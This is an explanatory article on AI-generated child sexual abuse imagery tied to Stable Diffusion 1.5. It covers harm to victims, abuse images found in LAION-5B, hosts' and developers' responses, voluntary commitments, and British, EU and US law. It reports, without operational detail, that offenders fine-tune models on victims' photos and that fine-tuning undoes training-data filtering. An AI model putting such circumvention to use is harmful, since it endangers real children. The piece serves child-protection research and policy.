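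No published figure shows what share of this material is now made with Stable Diffusion. Thorn's statement is two years old, and since then newer image models have spread and open video models have appeared. Many Civitai users took up Flux within months, and offenders may have switched to newer models as readily, though they have the same reasons as other users to stay with 1.5. Other models probably produced most of the thousands of videos found in 2025. Withholding the models' names is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders cannot tell how much of today's material still comes from the 2022 release or models derived from it.

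### Whom the images harm

Some of the children in AI images are survivors whose abusers photographed them years ago. Offenders have long collected pictures of particular victims, and a fine-tune or LoRA trained on those pictures can produce an unlimited number of new ones. In 2024 the IWF described one web page with links to models of 128 named victims. One victim was a girl it calls Olivia, who is now in her twenties. In 2018, five years after the authorities rescued her from her abuser, IWF analysts had counted pictures of her at least 347 times in three months. In December 2025 analysts found 202 models on one forum, including some of known victims, child actors and young athletes.

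Survivors describe a loss of control. One, whom The Guardian called Megan, feared that altered pictures would make it look as if the abuse had not harmed her. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, cited by the IWF, nearly 70% of survivors constantly feared that someone who had seen their images would recognise them, and 30% said this had happened. That survey predates image generators. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) considers it almost certain that such harms persist when AI multiplies or alters the pictures, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether AI images cause a different kind of trauma.

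Other victims had no connection with abuse until someone altered an ordinary photograph of them. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudify apps, and investigators identified 11 boys as having made or shared the images. In the UK, children can report sexual images of themselves to a confidential service called Report Remove. InternetUA reported in October 2026 that the service had already received 420 reports that year from children who believed the images had been faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

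Blackmailers also use such pictures. In one analysis of financial extortion reports to the US national centre, 11% of those with identifiable tactics involved fabricated sexual images of the child. These figures cover harm from image tools in general. Few of the reports include the name of the model an app used, so Stable Diffusion's role is unknown.

The third kind of harm is to children who do not appear in any AI image. Police try to identify and rescue the children in new abuse pictures, and a convincing picture of a nonexistent child can waste their time. Editing a real photograph can also remove details that would have helped them find the child. The IWF also reports that an offender passed off real abuse images as AI-generated until police matched them with a national database.

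Nobody has measured how much time investigators lose to these images, but the forum studies show roughly how long classification alone takes. Twelve IWF analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours on the 2023 images and 130.5 hours on those from 2024, or about 28 and 39 seconds per image. In 2024 the analysts also had to sort the lawful images, so the increase doesn't prove that the images had become harder to judge. The IWF thinks it is unlikely to send police looking for a child who doesn't exist, because it refers a case only when it has identifying details such as a name or school. The risk is greater for police who seize a computer containing thousands of unlabelled pictures.

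### The claim that synthetic images have no victim

Some offenders defend AI images as harmless, and a few philosophers have taken a version of the argument seriously. In a 2018 discussion of computer-generated images and other substitutes, Moen and Sterri suggested that material made without a real child might not be harmful in itself, and that it might give some people with a sexual interest in children an outlet that kept them from abusing anyone.

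Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that the argument assumes images quite unlike much of what investigators find. A picture of Olivia has a victim, as does one made from a classmate's holiday photograph. These victims are harmed, and police lose time, whether or not the viewer ever touches a child. These harms are enough to refute the claim that AI CSAM as a whole is harmless.

Harm is harder to establish when an image resembles no real child and its maker keeps it private. The argument then depends mainly on how viewing affects the viewer, and the evidence is weaker. The IWF says that AI CSAM increases the risk of contact offending. It cites a survey of 5,171 people by the Finnish organisation Protect Children, in which 44% said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought it. But the respondents chose to take part in the survey, which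 was anonymous and covered CSAM in general. People already inclined to approach children may also view more CSAM, so the survey cannot establish that viewing it caused the approaches.

The opposing evidence has a similar weakness. Some studies of whole populations found fewer sexual offences where pornography, including CSAM, became easier to obtain. Ó Ciardha and colleagues object that these studies were not controlled experiments and are difficult to interpret. They also acknowledge gaps in their own case, calling the evidence for a direct link between offending and the belief that nobody is harmed "scant".

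There is little sign that AI images have replaced photographs of abuse. They made up only about 1% of the files in the communities Thorn sampled, and the IWF found many forum users who dismissed them and wanted only pictures of real abuse. These findings count against some offenders' prediction that synthetic images would make real ones unnecessary, though they do not rule out an effect on individuals.

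Ó Ciardha and colleagues allow that some carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from AI CSAM, might help certain people avoid offending, provided that it could not depict real children and was not made from images of them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 meets neither condition, because its training data included photographs of real children and anyone who has the weights can train it to depict a particular child.

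## Responses to child abuse imagery by developers, hosts and governments

In September 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began checking LAION-5B for abuse images, after someone outside the observatory had noticed suspicious content in the index and been unable to get anyone to act. That December, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. People who worked with the index had told stories about such content before, but nobody had measured it, partly because searching for abuse images is illegal for most people.

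### What the search could and could not find

LAION-5B contains links to images and their captions, so Thiel could check it without downloading the images. He submitted links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image, converts it into a hash and compares the hash with those of known abuse images. PhotoDNA hashes still match after small changes to an image, whereas an ordinary file hash changes completely if a single pixel does. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which has permission to view such material, examined the matches and removed false ones. Thorn's software, which estimates whether a previously unknown image shows abuse, flagged more images for the centre to check.

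The true number is probably higher than Thiel's count. Hash matching recognises only images that some organisation already has on file, and Thiel concentrated on the entries that seemed most likely to be abusive. About 30% of the links he checked no longer worked, though they may have worked when developers collected their training images. In an interview for Hendrix's *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), Thiel said the total was probably at least 30% higher than his count, and guessed it might be two to five times as high.

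LAION had tried to filter out abuse images with its own software and a list of keywords, some of which made little sense. "Underaged", for instance, is a legal concept, and there is no particular reason to expect an image model to recognise it. Thiel thought LAION could have removed every known abuse image if it had worked with a child-protection organisation while building the index.

The finding does less to explain why Stable Diffusion can produce abuse images. The suspected images made up about one in 1.8 million entries, and the developers trained the model on only parts of LAION-5B, so nobody knows how many of the suspected images it learned from. Thiel attributed the ability to a combination of abuse images, ordinary pictures of children and pictures of adult sex. A model trained without the abuse images could still have combined the other two. Thorn argues that abuse images in the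 training data shape everything a model produces, even its harmless pictures. The weights would be slightly different without these images, but nobody has shown how much difference they made. Even if the effect was small, it is bad for the children in the images that a company used pictures of their abuse to build a product.

### The dataset returns and version 1.5 disappears

Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 wherever feasible, unless the models had safety measures. He called 1.5 a "toxic base-level model" and estimated that thousands of models were based on it. In the previous couple of months, he had seen at least five cases in which people had apparently used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of schoolchildren.

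He did not think this was an argument against open-source machine learning, though some of his colleagues did. He could do the study only because LAION had published its index, and he suspected that closed models had similar problems that outsiders could not check. That is a good argument for publishing training data but a weaker one for publishing weights, since a company could let outsiders inspect its data and still keep the model on its own servers.

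LAION took its datasets offline almost immediately. Cleaning them was difficult because a public record of the deleted links would have served as a directory of abuse images. After removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations, LAION released a new version on 30 August 2024. Thorn found what appeared to be a copy of the original dataset on Hugging Face, which disabled access after Thorn reported it. These measures did not affect the models that developers had already trained.

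Stability AI responded to concerns about version 1.5 by saying, correctly, that Runway had released it, although Stability AI had once called that release a leak of its own property. The model stayed on Runway's Hugging Face page until the end of August 2024, eight months after Thiel's report. It disappeared after David Evan Harris and David Willner, who were writing an essay about the role of hosting sites, contacted some of the organisations involved. Hugging Face told them that it had not removed the model. Runway gave a reason unrelated to child safety, saying that it had planned to retire research models it no longer maintained.

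When Thorn published its case study that November, it had found no sign that GitHub or Civitai had removed their copies.

### What Thorn asked of hosts

Thorn wanted hosting companies to remove models trained on CSAM or able to produce it, and to restore them only after developers had fixed them. It also wanted developers to find, report and remove CSAM in their training data. The companies told Thorn that they did not know which models were affected and lacked the technology to detect CSAM at scale. Thorn replied that some of this information was available. It also saw a financial obstacle, because hosting sites make money by offering models and would have to pay for the checks.

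The companies' first excuse cannot apply to version 1.5, which Thorn and Stanford had both publicly named. It is more plausible for the thousands of models derived from 1.5, whose uploaders may not say what they trained on. Taken literally, the request to remove every model *able* to produce CSAM could cover almost any capable open image model, because users can add missing abilities by fine-tuning.

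Thorn acknowledged that better work by the original developers would have achieved little unless the hobbyists who retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for pornography had also changed their practices. Thorn had not spoken to the hobbyists, but from what it had seen, many doubted that AI images did harm or that such measures would work. It suggested giving them training datasets that larger institutions had cleaned and outsiders had audited.

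### The Safety by Design commitments

In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, another US non-profit, announced voluntary commitments called Safety by Design. The first companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI, and Invoke joined later. They promised to make their models less able to produce CSAM, to detect more of what people still produced, and to limit the spread of the models used to make it.

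The paper that set out the recommended measures called for models that could produce CSAM to be withdrawn, at least temporarily, until they were made safer. Thorn considered Stable Diffusion 1.5 an obvious example. Months later, Civitai and Microsoft-owned GitHub were still hosting it. Civitai is listed both as a contributor to the paper and among the companies that made the commitments. Hugging Face helped write the paper, but Thorn does not list it among those companies, and Runway is listed as neither.

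Thorn publishes progress reports on the measures the companies say they have adopted, but these are not independent audits. In late 2024 Thorn was still working with standards bodies in the hope of making outside audits possible. It also called for figures on how much abuse material existed before and after a measure took effect, which would be a much better test of whether the commitments help children. Thorn did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. It said that some companies would refuse to sign, and others would sign and then do nothing or move too slowly.

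### Does filtering the training data work?

One recommended measure is to keep pictures of children out of any training data that contains adult sexual content. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI had instead removed the sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the removal of children in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They could not lawfully or ethically use abuse images, so they chose a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. They tested whether a determined user could still generate that combination with a model trained on many images of glasses but almost none of children.

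The researchers first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. The best found 94% of them, which would leave millions undetected in a dataset of billions of images. They then trained small image models from scratch on two public datasets, with and without filtering, and asked people to judge the results.

They measured difficulty by the number of attempts a user needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

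1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

and the researchers looked for the smallest *n* that brings this to 95%. For the filtered models it was never more than 12, which means that at least one attempt in five succeeded. This was only a few more attempts than the unfiltered models needed. Filtering did have one sizeable effect, which was that the children in the pictures looked at least six years older.

Further training on pictures of children removed most of the protection from filtering. One filtered model then needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no more. The age difference fell to about three years. The researchers found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models trained to depict one particular child. Filtering therefore seems not to protect a child whose pictures an offender already has.

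Better detection of abuse imagery in training data would not solve this problem, because fine-tuning can teach a model to draw what was filtered out. To imitate a perfect filter, researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's release, so the training data could not have included pictures of it. The unmodified model could not draw the character, but after fine-tuning it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures.

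Glasses are a simple addition to a face, and a filtered model might have more difficulty combining children with sexual scenes, so the small number of attempts may understate the protection. But the researchers expect larger models trained on more data to be better at such combinations. They conclude that filtering offers limited protection when a company keeps the weights and none when it releases them. The conclusion about released weights seems right for someone prepared to fine-tune a model or download another person's fine-tune, but a casual user of the unmodified model would still face a little more difficulty. Filtering also has drawbacks for everyone else, since filtered models were less likely to draw young women when asked for a woman or a mother, and one became worse at drawing playgrounds.

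### United Kingdom: models made for abuse

British law already covered AI abuse images, but it did not cover the fine-tunes and LoRAs that offenders made to produce them. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. The definition includes programs, electronic information and services, so it can cover a small add-on file as well as a complete model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

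People have a defence if they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the file was. A hosting site commits no offence by storing a user's upload if it did not know what the upload was and removes it promptly once it finds out. If a company commits the offence, directors who consented to it are also guilty.

The UK offence does not cover developers of general models. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, published in May, describes the targets as offenders who "optimise AI models specifically" for abuse. The offence depends on the purpose for which someone made or adapted the model. Version 1.5 therefore appears to fall outside it, despite the abuse images in its training data. Fine-tunes that hobbyists made for adult pornography also appear to fall outside it, even though Thorn found that offenders preferred them. An offender who uses any of these models to make abuse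 images still commits a crime.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of it has taken effect, according to *Crime and Policing Act what police forces need to know now*, a July guide by the law firm DWF. Section 255 lets ministers decide when the image-generator offence takes effect, and they had not set a date by the end of July. The Act also extends an existing ban on manuals for child abusers to cover instructions for making AI abuse images.

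A second part of the Act allows the government to create legal defences for authorised testers who check whether a model can produce CSAM. Without a defence, a developer who runs such a test risks committing a crime if the model does so. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, argued in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed. The authorised testers would include technology companies and child-safety charities, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The defences can also cover tests for intimate images of adults.

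The power to create these defences took effect on 29 June 2026, but testers have no protection until the government makes detailed regulations and authorises the testers. The scheme permits testing but does not require it. Testing before release is especially valuable for open weights because the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards. But fine-tuning can still give a model that passes the ability to produce abuse imagery, just as it has given models the ability to produce Pokémon images.

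### European Union: a directive under revision

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers realistic images of children who do not exist. It lets member states exempt people who make such images purely for private use, provided that there is no risk of the images spreading and that no real abuse material was used to produce them. A prosecutor could argue that an image made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 fails the last condition because the model's training data included abuse material, although the directive's drafters are unlikely to have had training data in mind.

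The European Commission proposed a revised directive in February 2024 to bring AI images more clearly within the law. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted for a version that also covered AI systems designed or adapted mainly for child sexual abuse. Like the British offence, this would apply to purpose-made models but not to the developers of general ones. In October 2026 the IWF was still urging the EU to act.

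### United States: private possession

American law depends largely on whether an image shows a real child. Federal law treats an image altered to show an identifiable child as child pornography. For wholly invented children, prosecutors generally rely on obscenity law, because in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on virtual child pornography. It reasoned that producing such images harmed no actual child. Obscenity law has a gap, however, because the Court had ruled in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that the government could not punish people merely for having obscene material at home.

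In October 2026 the 7th Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these precedents in *United States v. Anderegg*, in which prosecutors had accused a man of making abuse images with Stable Diffusion. It ruled that the Constitution protects private possession of AI abuse images that depict no real person and never leave the home. According to *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026), Judge John Z. Lee seemed uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to reconsider both precedents. The ruling does not protect people who share such images, and possessing them privately would be illegal in Britain.

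The finding about LAION-5B complicates the idea that these images involve no real child. If a model was trained partly on photographs of abuse, prosecutors could argue that everything it produces involves real victims. But it would be hard to show that a few photographs among billions had affected any particular picture, and the picture might not resemble any of the victims.

These American rules deal with images. Someone who trains a LoRA on real abuse photographs already commits a crime by possessing them, but whether the resulting file is also illegal is less clear. The federal definition of a visual depiction includes data convertible into an image, which might cover a model that reproduces abuse photographs from its training data. Thorn notes that experts still disagree about whether a model that has memorised an image contains a copy of it. The legal position of developers who unknowingly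 collected abuse images is also uncertain. Thiel told Hendrix that the laws usually concern more intentional conduct than having a thousand such images among almost six billion.
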